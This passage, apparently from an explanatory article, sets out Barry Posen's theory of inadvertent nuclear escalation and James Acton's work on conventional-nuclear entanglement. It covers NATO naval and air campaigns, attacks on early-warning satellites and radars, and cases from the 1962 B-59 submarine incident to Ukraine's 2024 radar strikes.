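# Inadvertent Escalation and Conventional-Nuclear Entanglement: Posen, Acton and the Debate on Military AI

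## How did Posen think a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it?

Inadvertent escalation is pressure to use nuclear weapons that grows out of conventional fighting, although neither side meant the fighting to have that effect. The American political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in the last decade of the Cold War, when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both kept large conventional forces and thousands of nuclear weapons in and around Europe. He first presented it in an article on NATO's northern flank, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and then at length in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992, or 1991 in other listings).

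### Second-strike forces and the kinds of escalation

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. If one state could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a single attack, the victim's threat to retaliate would be empty, and the stronger state could attack or dictate terms. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them "counterforce". Nuclear states have spent heavily to make counterforce difficult by putting missiles in hardened silos or hiding them in submarines.

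A government that sees those protections failing during a war may doubt that it will still be able to retaliate later. That doubt gives it a reason to use some nuclear weapons early, a pressure usually called crisis instability. Posen described the underlying fear to Dmitry Filipoff in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC): "No nuclear-armed country likes losing its secure second-strike capability."

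Posen was concerned with a pressure to escalate that would accompany land, naval or air warfare in the normal course of events, even if every machine worked and every officer obeyed orders. This differs from accidental escalation, which comes from a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act, as when a faulty computer reports missiles that do not exist or an officer fires without orders. It also differs from deliberate escalation, which is chosen for its expected advantage. NATO openly threatened deliberate escalation under its doctrine of flexible response, by which the alliance would meet a Soviet invasion with conventional forces first and reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if those forces failed.

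In Posen's account, someone still decides to use a nuclear weapon, and has reasons for doing so. The escalation is inadvertent because nobody intended the situation that made those reasons look good. So better locks on warheads and more reliable computers, which are sensible remedies for accidents, would do little about the danger he had in mind.

### From an air raid or a sunk submarine to a nuclear decision

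The sequence begins with a campaign that has conventional aims, such as winning control of the air or protecting shipping. During the campaign, the attacker destroys or endangers some of the defender's nuclear forces, the radars that would warn of a nuclear attack, or the links through which leaders send their orders. The defender's leaders can see the losses but don't know the motive. Suppose NATO bombers knock out a radar to open a safe route to a railway bridge. To leaders in Moscow, the gap in coverage looks the same as one made to clear the way for a nuclear strike.

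The leaders then have to act on what they can see. They may put their remaining nuclear forces on higher alert and disperse them. They may give field commanders authority to fire in case they lose contact with headquarters. They may also consider a limited nuclear strike, perhaps against a military target far from any city, to make the attacker stop. A government that fears it is about to lose its deterrent sees these steps as precautions. The attacker knows that its own campaign is conventional, so it tends to read them as preparation for nuclear aggression. It raises its own alert level or hurries to strike the dispersing forces, which gives the defender more reason for its original fear.

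A state with a shrinking nuclear force has strong reason not to start a nuclear exchange, since the reply might destroy what it has left. Posen therefore wrote of pressures and risks and did not predict that leaders would give way. But this reason for restraint applies mainly to all-out nuclear use, and Posen told Filipoff that he had worried about a smaller step, in which the Soviet Union might "use nuclear weapons to warn the U.S. to back off". Ships at sea were possible targets for such a warning. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) reviewed criticism of American naval strategy and reported, among other dangers, that attacks on Soviet missile submarines might lead to the sinking of American aircraft carriers. A nuclear strike on a carrier would kill thousands of sailors but no city dwellers, which might make it easier for a frightened leadership to contemplate.

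### Three causes

Posen names three causes that could turn a conventional war nuclear even when both governments want to avoid nuclear war: the security dilemma, military organisations' preference for offensive operations, and the fog of war. These correspond to international relations theory, organisation theory and strategic theory, the three bodies of theory on which he built the book's framework.

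A security dilemma exists when the measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. NATO needed to keep Soviet attack submarines away from the Atlantic convoys that would carry American reinforcements to Europe, and one way was to hunt those submarines close to their home ports. Soviet missile submarines operated in the same waters, so a campaign to defend shipping would also threaten part of the Soviet second-strike force. The dilemma explains the first step in the escalation, where an operation with a defensive purpose endangers nuclear forces, and the last, where the defender's precautions alarm the attacker.

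Posen looked to the habits of military organisations to explain why a side would use its offensive option despite knowing the risk, since the security dilemma alone does not explain it. These organisations tend to prefer the offensive because it lets them fight to their own plan and forces the enemy to improvise. They also judge an operation by its military results and treat its effect on an opponent's nuclear calculations as another office's responsibility. Political leaders may therefore discover in the middle of a war, when changing plans is hard, that their forces are carrying out a plan whose nuclear implications no civilian has examined. Posen later recalled to Filipoff that, in the 1980s, he thought the US Navy had invested too much in the offensive to hold back.

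He feared that this habit would do harm before any shooting began. Missile submarines are much easier to find if an opposing submarine can follow them as they leave port. A navy seeking a tactical advantage would therefore press to surge attack submarines into the Barents Sea during the crisis. That would have sped up the crisis, and Posen thought it might have led to "an entirely unnecessary war".

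The fog of war, a term associated with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the late, partial and often false information on which commanders act. In the middle of Posen's chain of events, it keeps the defender from knowing whether a loss is a side effect of conventional fighting or the start of a disarming attack. The attacker may not know what it has done either. A submarine captain who fires at a sound contact under the ice may be unsure whether the target carried torpedoes or ballistic missiles. The captain's government may learn of the sinking days later, or never, and until it does, it cannot reassure the other side about the loss.

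American intelligence agencies were slow to understand Soviet naval plans even in peacetime, which suggests how much confusion a war could cause. In 1973 the Soviet Union gave its missile submarines a critical role in its war plans and gave the rest of its navy the job of protecting them. The agencies did not properly recognise either change until the early 1980s. A wartime staff would have had to make such judgements within hours and while under attack.

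The causes matter most in combination. If each side had perfect information, it could see what the other was attacking and why, although this would not restore the submarines already sunk. If the armed services had no preference between attack and defence, a government could more easily keep its forces away from sensitive targets. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a Dutch study of Russia's war against Ukraine, still uses close versions of these three causes and adds a fourth that owes more to James Acton's later work on command and warning systems.

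### The air war over Central Europe

Posen's first case study is the air war. NATO planned to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger ground forces by attacking airfields, bridges and supply routes behind the front from the air. Before its aircraft could do that safely, they had to break through the Pact's dense network of radars, surface-to-air missiles and fighters. Air forces call this the suppression of enemy air defences. Posen thought it important enough to model such a campaign in the book's first appendix.

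The same radars and missiles that protected a Polish railway junction from NATO's bombers also protected the western Soviet Union from NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft. Many NATO strike aircraft could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs, and radar operators could not tell which a plane was carrying. If NATO had suppressed these defences, it would therefore have opened corridors for a nuclear attack and shortened the warning of one. NATO had also decided in 1979 to station 464 nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Western Europe. These flew low to avoid detection, and gaps in radar coverage would have made them even harder to detect.

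Airfields raised a similar problem. The Soviet air forces, like NATO's, had aircraft that could deliver conventional or nuclear weapons, so bombing a runway to stop conventional sorties would also have deprived the Soviet Union of some of its means of nuclear attack in Europe. Soviet commanders who lost aircraft in these attacks would have had a motive to disperse the rest or ask for permission to use them.

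None of this would have disarmed the Soviet Union, which kept most of its strategic missiles in silos on its own territory, far from the fighting. The air case is therefore more convincing as an argument about the loss of defence and warning than about the loss of a second-strike force. It is persuasive because Soviet leaders would have grown uncertain as they lost sight of their western approaches when they most needed to watch them.

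### Why the ground balance mattered

The book's longest chapter, on tanks and infantry, matters to the argument because the course of the ground war would have affected how long pressures toward unintended nuclear use had to build. If the Warsaw Pact could have broken through within days, NATO would have faced a deliberate decision about nuclear first use almost at once, leaving little time for slower pressures to develop. If NATO could hold, the conventional phase might have lasted for weeks, long enough for losses of radars, aircraft and submarines to accumulate.

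The balance also determined how badly NATO needed the risky operations. If it was close to collapse, it might feel obliged to bomb deep and attack everywhere, but with a fair chance of holding the line it could leave some targets alone. To test NATO's chances, Posen used what he called the attrition-FEBA expansion model (FEBA stands for "forward edge of the battle area", the front line). The model compares the forces NATO could supply with the forces it would need as the attacker pushed salients into the line, given assumptions about the rate of losses and the speed of advance. His results made him more hopeful about NATO's defence than many of his contemporaries were. His case for restraint in the air and at sea depends on those results, so a reader who thinks NATO would have lost quickly on the ground has more reason to doubt that it could have held back.

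### Missile submarines in the north

The naval case is the older and better known of the two, and dates to the 1982 article. *US maritime strategy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how close NATO territory in northern Norway was to the Soviet missile submarines, which operated largely in the Barents Sea off the Kola Peninsula. Major naval and land bases and parts of the Soviet early-warning system were also nearby. A conventional campaign there could hardly have avoided all of them.

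The Soviet navy planned to keep its missile submarines in these home waters and defend them there, in what Western analysts called bastions. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), the Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles for about 75 per cent of its strategic nuclear strike force, leaving about a quarter for submarines and bombers together. Yet up to two-thirds of its general-purpose naval forces may have had the task of guarding the submarines, which suggests that it did not regard them as expendable.

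In January 1986, four years after Posen's article, the US Navy made public its Maritime Strategy. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, the naval analyst Brad Dismukes says the strategy's most important innovation was a mission to send American attack submarines under the ice of the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk to sink Soviet missile submarines. Rear Admiral Michael McDevitt, who helped to carry the strategy into naval programmes, says in CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming* that the aim was to eliminate or substantially reduce the Soviet nuclear reserve. He also calls the strategy "strategically dangerous".

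McDevitt's account complicates the label "inadvertent". A navy that sinks missile submarines to shrink the enemy's nuclear reserve is conducting counterforce with conventional weapons, and has chosen to escalate. The escalation is inadvertent if the navy sinks the same submarines while hunting attack submarines or protecting convoys. The distinction matters for assigning responsibility and designing remedies, because a government can call off a deliberate campaign against missile submarines but may not know that another campaign is sinking them. To Soviet leaders, the two would have looked much alike. As Posen put it to Filipoff, conventional strikes on these submarines "turned the conventional phase into the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack".

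An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure might have built long before the force was gone. Suppose a state has 20 missile submarines and loses one every two days. After *t* days it has 20 − *t*/2 left, so the force falls to half on day 20 and to nothing on day 40. Now suppose its leaders believe they need at least 12 to be sure of retaliating. They reach that limit on day 16. If 5 of the 20 were in dockyards when the war began and cannot sail, only 15 count, and the leaders reach the limit on day 6. After three or four sinkings, they can project when they will reach it, and they have to make any decision they want to take from a position of strength before then.

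The same calculation can also support the other side of the argument. Missiles in silos could be destroyed within an hour, but submarines would be sunk one at a time over weeks, giving governments time to talk, signal or call off the hunt. Ambassador Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander, described critics of anti-submarine operations as taking a valid analysis of vulnerable land-based missiles, the "use or lose" problem, and applying it at sea. He thought the argument had limited practical relevance before the START II arms-control treaty of January 1993, which was to move more of Russia's deterrent onto submarines. Losing a dozen submarines would not have left Moscow helpless, because three-quarters of the Soviet force was on land. But the submarines were the reserve, meant to survive if the silos did not, and losing them would have left the land-based missiles as the last means of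 retaliation just as the war was going badly.

Perse's (1986) study of official American statements from 1970 to 1985, *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, found that defence officials often said the Soviet Union expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines (SSBNs). Posen agrees that the Soviets expected these attacks, and suspects that the Walker spy ring, which sold American naval secrets to Moscow, had helped them. This makes the fog of war somewhat less important in the northern case. Soviet leaders could have been alarmed without misreading anything, because the loss of the submarines would have been real and the American purpose roughly what they supposed. But they could not have known whether a nuclear strike would follow.

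### What Posen recommended

Posen proposed that NATO stay on the defensive in the north, relying on barriers of submarines, aircraft and listening devices at narrow passages and holding the submarine offensive in reserve. His book compares "offensive" with "defensive" sea control in its last case chapter and models a barrier defence in an appendix. Soviet submarines bound for the Atlantic had to pass Norway's North Cape and then the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main chokepoint, at Iceland, was over 1,500 miles from the Soviet bases and had large NATO navies around it. Posen was more critical of the plan to sail aircraft carriers north and bomb the Kola Peninsula than he was of the submarine offensive. He thought it absurdly risky to the ships, given how little the airstrikes would achieve.

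Supporters of the offensive replied that threatening the bastions forced the Soviet navy to keep its best attack submarines at home as guards, away from the convoys. Posen countered that the existence of American attack submarines posed that threat whatever their orders, so the Soviet guards would stay home anyway. The estimate that up to two-thirds of the general-purpose fleet was on guard duty fits his argument, but it also fits the supporters' view, since the Soviet navy may have stayed back because it expected an offensive. The recommendation also suited the Atlantic better than the Pacific, where the Soviet base at Petropavlovsk opened directly onto the ocean, with no chokepoint.

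Posen also recommended that civilians read operational plans for themselves, which they seldom did, so that they could recognise the pressures of a conventional war. He wrote in 1982 that leaders in both superpowers had to recognise these pressures and guard against them, and that underestimating the risk did harm even in peacetime. He recalled to Filipoff that even the nuclear war plans had been hard for civilian officials to see, and that the Norwegians had been so pleased to hear the Americans were coming that they did not ask many questions about why. He credits the debate over the Maritime Strategy with prompting at least some policymakers to think about the problem.

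The war Posen analyzed never took place. "Fortunately we never ran the experiment," he says of the Maritime Strategy. Its advocates believed that the threat to the submarines helped to deter a Soviet attack, but Posen knows of no thorough search of the Soviet archives that would show whether it did. His models can estimate how many radars or submarines a campaign would destroy, given their assumptions, but not how a frightened Politburo would have responded.

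Posen nevertheless meant the argument to apply to any pair of states with both conventional and nuclear weapons, and he rejected the optimistic view that small and medium nuclear powers could easily reach stable balances. The sum above suggests one reason to doubt that view, since a state with four missile submarines, or a few dozen missiles at a handful of bases, could lose a large share of its deterrent in a single day of conventional war.

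## What did Acton add with the idea of entanglement?

The dangers Posen described arose because NATO would have fought close to Soviet radars and missile submarines. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the argument to satellites, radars and transmitters that may be thousands of miles from the fighting. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, a 2018 article in *International Security*, he also considered what the United States might do if it lost such systems itself.

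### Three forms of entanglement

Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, credits the term "entanglement" to the American political scientist John Steinbruner, who in 2000 described how Russian early-warning radars would lie close to a confrontation in Central Europe, within reach of conventional weapons even in a minor conflict. Writers now use the word more broadly, for any mixing of nuclear forces and their C3I (command, control, communication and intelligence systems) with non-nuclear forces, and for the exposure of those nuclear forces and systems to non-nuclear attack. *Entanglement* (2017), which Acton edited and Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wrote with two Chinese co-authors, lists three forms.

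Some delivery systems can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. According to Acton, Li and Zhao in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, a single version of China's DF-26 missile reportedly takes both kinds, so an enemy hunting conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones. Acton later wrote about such missiles separately and pointed out that an enemy can be unsure of the warhead for much longer before launch than after it. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces may also share bases or support. Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers on the same airfields as other aircraft, and some American and Russian ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines. The remaining form of entanglement is the threat that non-nuclear weapons pose to nuclear weapons and their C3I, wherever these are.

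The 2018 article concentrates on C3I. In a shorter brief, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), Acton explains that these assets are entangled if they serve both nuclear and conventional operations or if conventional weapons can reach them. A radar that gives only nuclear warning is entangled if a cruise missile can destroy it, but an enemy fighting a conventional war has little reason to attack it. The danger is much greater if the radar also supports conventional operations in that war.

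### Why C3I became easier to threaten

In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) names four drivers of entanglement, one of which is the improvement of non-nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, as he noted in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), an attacker could generally reach an opponent's command and warning systems only with nuclear weapons. Cyber weapons, accurate conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons can now reach them too. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in low orbit in 2007. Gallagher and Sankaran, in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, report that China and Russia have since developed ways to interfere with early-warning satellites at much higher altitudes.

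The United States has also come to rely more on dual-use assets, and Acton thinks China and Russia probably have too. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. Acton wrote in 2018 that, once it retired older systems, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, supported by a handful of aircraft and ground stations. He found too little public information to say whether Russian and Chinese backups had also shrunk. Finally, all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the other side's C3I.

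These trends make what Acton calls an "incidental attack" both more likely and more harmful. In such an attack, a state strikes an adversary's dual-use C3I with non-nuclear weapons to weaken the adversary's conventional operations, but also degrades its nuclear command and control. The attack is "incidental" because the harm to nuclear command is a side effect, though the attacker hits the satellite or radar deliberately.

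A country can make its opponent's satellites targets in a conventional war by deploying new weapons. Early-warning satellites are probably the best current means of detecting the launch of long-range boost-glide weapons, which ride a rocket upwards and then glide to their targets at very high speed. If the United States deployed conventional versions, Russia would need its early-warning satellites to detect them, even though those satellites may have had no role in conventional operations before. The United States would then have a new reason to attack the satellites.

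### An attack on early-warning satellites

In Acton's main example, Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe during a regional war, and American missile defences shoot down enough of them to affect the fighting. The defences rely on satellites that detect missile launches, so Moscow attacks the satellites to get its missiles through. China could have the same motive in a war in Asia.

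The same satellites watch for nuclear missiles aimed at the United States. General William Shelton, then head of the American military's space command, acknowledged in 2014 that losing just one could end the country's ability to monitor all potential launches continuously. The first successful attack on a satellite might therefore leave a gap in that monitoring, whereas sinking the missile submarines in Posen's scenario would have taken weeks.

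What happens next depends on what the victim concludes. Acton describes three mechanisms, and the example fits two of them much better than the third.

### Crisis instability

In most of Posen's cases, escalation occurs through crisis instability. A state that fears losing its deterrent may disperse its missiles or make nuclear threats and, in extreme circumstances, launch a limited nuclear strike.

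The loss of a few satellites would probably not push the United States this far, because Washington is confident that its arsenal would survive. Acton and colleagues think that could change, most likely if American links to the nuclear forces became vulnerable. The mechanism applies more readily when the United States is the attacker. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States might strike the radars to prevent this. Moscow could take such a strike as the opening of an attack on its nuclear forces. If it lost its early-warning satellites instead, it might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars detected an attack or were destroyed.

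So both sides might lose warning of a nuclear attack while fighting over satellites in what each regarded as a conventional contest. Analysts disagree about whether fear of disarmament would lead to nuclear use, and Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the "use it or lose it" reasoning altogether. Acton's other mechanisms do not require the victim to fear for its weapons.

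### Misinterpreted warning

Misinterpreted warning occurs when the victim of a conventional attack on its C3I believes that the attack is preparation for a nuclear one. For example, Washington might conclude that Russia had blinded the satellites to stop American defences from intercepting a limited nuclear strike on the United States, even though Moscow planned no such strike.

The size of the mistake depends on how well American officials understand the conventional motive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the attack they see a 2 per cent chance that Russia is preparing to use nuclear weapons, and a 90 per cent chance that it would attack the satellites if it were. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that Russia would attack the satellites without such plans, simply to help its conventional missiles, the attack raises their estimate that it is preparing to use nuclear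 weapons to only about 3.5 per cent. If they put that chance at 5 per cent, the same attack raises their estimate to about 27 per cent.

The arithmetic gives some support to critics who doubt that a well-informed government would assume the worst. It also supports the argument by Acton and his Chinese co-authors that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely are more inclined, in wartime, to interpret ambiguous events in the worst possible way. A president also might not wait for certainty, because even a small chance of an imminent nuclear attack is alarming to a government that has just lost some of its ability to detect one.

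Acton thinks nuclear use is possible at this point but less likely than other responses. The United States could threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, and might later feel obliged to carry out the threat. It could also try to protect its remaining satellites by striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. If it had previously avoided deep strikes to keep the war limited, the other side would see these strikes as a major escalation.

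### The damage-limitation window

Washington might understand the attack perfectly and still feel pressure to act. American nuclear strategy aims to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war by destroying as many of the enemy's nuclear weapons as possible and intercepting those that survive. This would require sensors that can find mobile missiles and early-warning systems that can direct the defences. If China began to degrade these systems, or if Washington expected it to, American leaders could fear that they would no longer be able to limit the damage effectively by the time the war turned nuclear. Acton calls the remaining opportunity to do so the damage-limitation window.

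The possible responses are much the same as for misinterpreted warning, including nuclear threats and deep strikes on anti-satellite weapons, but the reasoning is different. The American nuclear weapons are safe, and Washington fears losing the chance to use them, or conventional forces, effectively against the enemy's arsenal.

Acton later added a preface to the article because he saw that readers might misunderstand this argument. He claims that leaders might be reluctant to give up trying to deprive China or Russia of a second-strike force, partly because politicians may not understand how badly the attempt would probably go. He does not think the United States could succeed. The damage-limitation window may therefore involve an error about the country's own capabilities, whereas misinterpreted warning involves one about the enemy's intentions. The window also depends on American doctrine,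 since it exists only if the government plans to limit damage in this way.

### Espionage that looks like an attack

Cyber espionage can set off these mechanisms without destroying anything. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that nuclear states have a strong and purely defensive reason to watch each other's nuclear forces in a crisis, because they want to notice any preparation for nuclear use. Cyber espionage is an attractive way to do this. But if China found American code in a network that serves its nuclear forces, its leaders might have to decide how to respond before its technicians could work out what the code does.

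Even if a state established that the code could only collect information, it would still have reason to worry, because the same flaw could let in destructive code until technicians found and fixed it. Espionage can also do harm, since data on the position of mobile missiles could guide an attack on them. A state usually cannot tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but finding an intruder in its network proves that some of its defences have failed. If China or Russia made such a discovery, the result could be crisis instability. The United States, which has more confidence in its arsenal, would be more likely to treat the intrusion as a prelude to nuclear use.

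Acton adds that malicious code aimed at conventional systems could spread to nuclear ones, and that a state might blame the wrong country for an intrusion. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it found that someone had broken into its military networks. It assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

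Fear of cyberattack can also do harm in peacetime. A government that worries about losing contact with its forces may give more officers the authority to launch, or remove electronic locks from warheads in case a hacker uses them to block a legitimate order. Both steps make unauthorised use easier and so would increase the risk of accidental escalation.

### Where Acton departs from Posen

Acton kept the core of Posen's argument. But Posen's advice to hold submarines back from Soviet waters has no easy equivalent for a satellite some 22,000 miles above the equator that may both support the fighting in Europe and warn of a nuclear attack on Washington. An opposing government can avoid attacking the satellite only by giving up a conventional advantage.

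Acton argues that American officials, too, could misread an attack or feel that time was running out. Posen worried mainly about how NATO's operations would affect Soviet leaders, and American analysts of later conflicts have usually asked how China or Russia would respond to American strikes. Acton says that since the end of the Cold War these analysts have scarcely considered how the United States would respond to Chinese or Russian strikes.

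Attacks on warning satellites could create pressure to escalate even if every missile submarine were safe at sea. In Posen's northern case, a larger or better-hidden Soviet force would have eased the pressure, because it would have taken longer to sink. But more warheads would not help Washington tell why Russia had attacked a satellite, or restore the warning that Washington had lost.

### The threat in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

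The Trump administration addressed the vulnerability of C3I in its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, a formal statement of American nuclear policy. It said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on its nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". To Acton's knowledge, no earlier administration had made that threat explicitly.

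Acton agreed that the problem was real. He conceded that the threat of nuclear retaliation would make some sense if the satellites had only nuclear functions, because an enemy would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear war. But an enemy losing a conventional war might attack dual-use satellites for conventional reasons, probably without killing anyone. A nuclear reply could start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions, so Moscow and Beijing might decide that the threat was a bluff and attack anyway. The president would then have to carry out the threat or back down, which would cast doubt on other American nuclear threats.

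This is a strong objection to using the threat as a deterrent, but not to warning adversaries. By 2019 Acton himself thought it might be useful to tell them, in less bellicose language, how dangerous such attacks would be. The administration kept to its position, and in 2020 Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, applied its language to dual-use satellites in remarks covered by The Diplomat's *Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control and the 'Non-Nuclear Strategic Attack'* (2020).

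Later administrations have not withdrawn the threat. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration used the narrower phrase "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, praised the first Trump administration's declaratory policy and said there would be no formal new posture review. That August he and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

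### Acton's remedies and what became of them

Acton's simplest remedy is to make officials and officers aware of the problem. An American commander who knows why Russia might attack a satellite is less likely to conclude from such an attack that a nuclear strike is coming, and one who knows how Moscow might see an attack on its radars may choose another target. He wanted one senior official, probably the under secretary for policy, to make sure the Pentagon considered these risks when it bought systems, wrote war plans and managed crises.

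The idea reached military planners. Acton briefed a Pentagon research programme in April 2018 (NSI, *Nuclear Entanglement*, 2018). Peczeli and Bahney (2021) cited his article in a study for US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order. Nobody outside government can say whether this changed a war plan. Planners' awareness of entanglement would also help more with misinterpreted warning than with the damage-limitation window, which can create pressure to escalate even when Washington understands the attacker's motive.

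Restraint in targeting is harder for a military. NATO has few forces near the Baltic states and would have to reinforce them quickly in a war, so Acton expects that the United States would strike deep inside Russia, including at C3I, to gain time. Stationing more troops near the Baltic states would reduce the need for such strikes but would also provoke Moscow. Acton wants a rule that the president must approve any cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or C3I, after seeing at least one option that would not affect them.

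Acton doubts that building separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions would work well, because of the cost and because a warning satellite cannot detect which type of warhead an incoming dual-capable missile carries. He prefers to put perhaps 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites that have other purposes. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated early-warning satellite, but the system could survive many more losses. In September 2026, *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons, 2026) still listed the wider renewal of American nuclear command and control as necessary work.

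Acton also proposed agreements between governments, though he admitted that they would be hard to reach. One would ban tests of anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, to protect the most important warning and communication satellites. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and other countries made similar pledges. These pledges offer some protection, but they do not cover lasers or satellites that attack other satellites.

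Acton also proposed a norm against cyber interference with C3I. Inspectors could not verify it, but a state that broke it would risk being caught and suffering the same interference in return. He was somewhat encouraged by a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial cyber theft, which China appeared to largely respect for a time. He also wanted the successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, to count long-range boost-glide weapons. New START expired in February 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, so any such limit would now need a new treaty.

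Acton still holds the theory, but his recommendations have gone further. He earlier mostly accepted existing American strategy and tried to make it less dangerous. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that the United States should stop targeting its adversaries' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and should say so. It should aim its nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and war-supporting industry. He also wants planners to weigh the case against any operation, conventional or nuclear, that could convince an adversary that its nuclear forces were next. Actually ending counterforce targeting would remove the purpose of the damage-limitation window, and might ease crisis instability if Moscow and Beijing believed the change was real.

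The Pentagon has moved a little in this direction. NBC News reported in August 2026 that its nuclear strategy review would give damage limitation less weight, although the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cautions that the damage-limitation requirement may survive. The review will also recommend more options for limited nuclear use, the form Acton thought a nuclear response to an attack on American C3I would most likely take.

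## How well does the theory fit what states have done?

The evidence has to come from episodes much smaller than the war Posen analysed. An episode can test the theory only if a conventional attack reached a state's nuclear forces or C3I and there is some record of how that state's leaders interpreted the attack and chose their response. The record is usually harder to find, because governments seldom publish what they feared in a crisis. Outsiders have to infer it from public statements and visible changes in nuclear alert levels. Four episodes, one from the Cold War and three since 2024, come close enough to meeting both conditions to be useful.

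### A Soviet submarine near Cuba, 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy hunted four Soviet diesel submarines on their way to Cuba. It wanted them to surface and identify themselves, and had no orders to sink them. It didn't know that each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. According to the National Security Archive (2012), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to fire it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

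On 24 October, the Navy had tried to prevent a misunderstanding by specifying that four or five harmless explosive charges would signal a submerged submarine to surface. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

On the night of 27 October, the submarine B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on board, later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructs the next few minutes from other officers' accounts. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the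 narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Parts of this story are uncertain. Arkhipov's own account does not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and none of the officers who described such an order had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. In a recollection printed in the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), another officer, Vadim Orlov, puts the captain's outburst before the submarine surfaced.

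If the story is broadly right, a conventional operation put a nuclear weapon at risk without anyone intending it, and Savitsky, who was in charge of the weapon, misread the operation as war. This is strong evidence for Posen's fog of war but weaker evidence for crisis instability, because Savitsky feared for his ship and not for the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The Americans had not breached his hull, so firing the torpedo would apparently have exceeded his instructions. Firing it would have been closer to accidental escalation than to the reasoned decision by a national leadership that Posen had in mind.

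### Two Russian warning radars, 2024

The nearest match so far to Acton's incidental attack came in May 2024, when Ukraine attacked two radar sites in the system that would warn Moscow of a nuclear missile attack. Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that Ukrainian drones struck the site at Armavir, east of Crimea, on 22 May and damaged at least one of its two radars. A second attack that month was aimed at a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the Orsk site but no damage to the radar.

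A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces in southern Ukraine. This is plausible for Armavir. Acton calculated that the radar there could detect ballistic missiles over a narrow sector that included Crimea, where Ukraine had begun to use American-supplied missiles. The Orsk radar faces the wrong way and is too far from the war to help Russia fight it. The attack on Armavir therefore fits Acton's model fairly well, but the attack on Orsk has no clear conventional motive.

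Russia's public response was verbal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response", and the senator Dmitry Rogozin speculated that the United States might have known about the attacks or even directed them. Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned.

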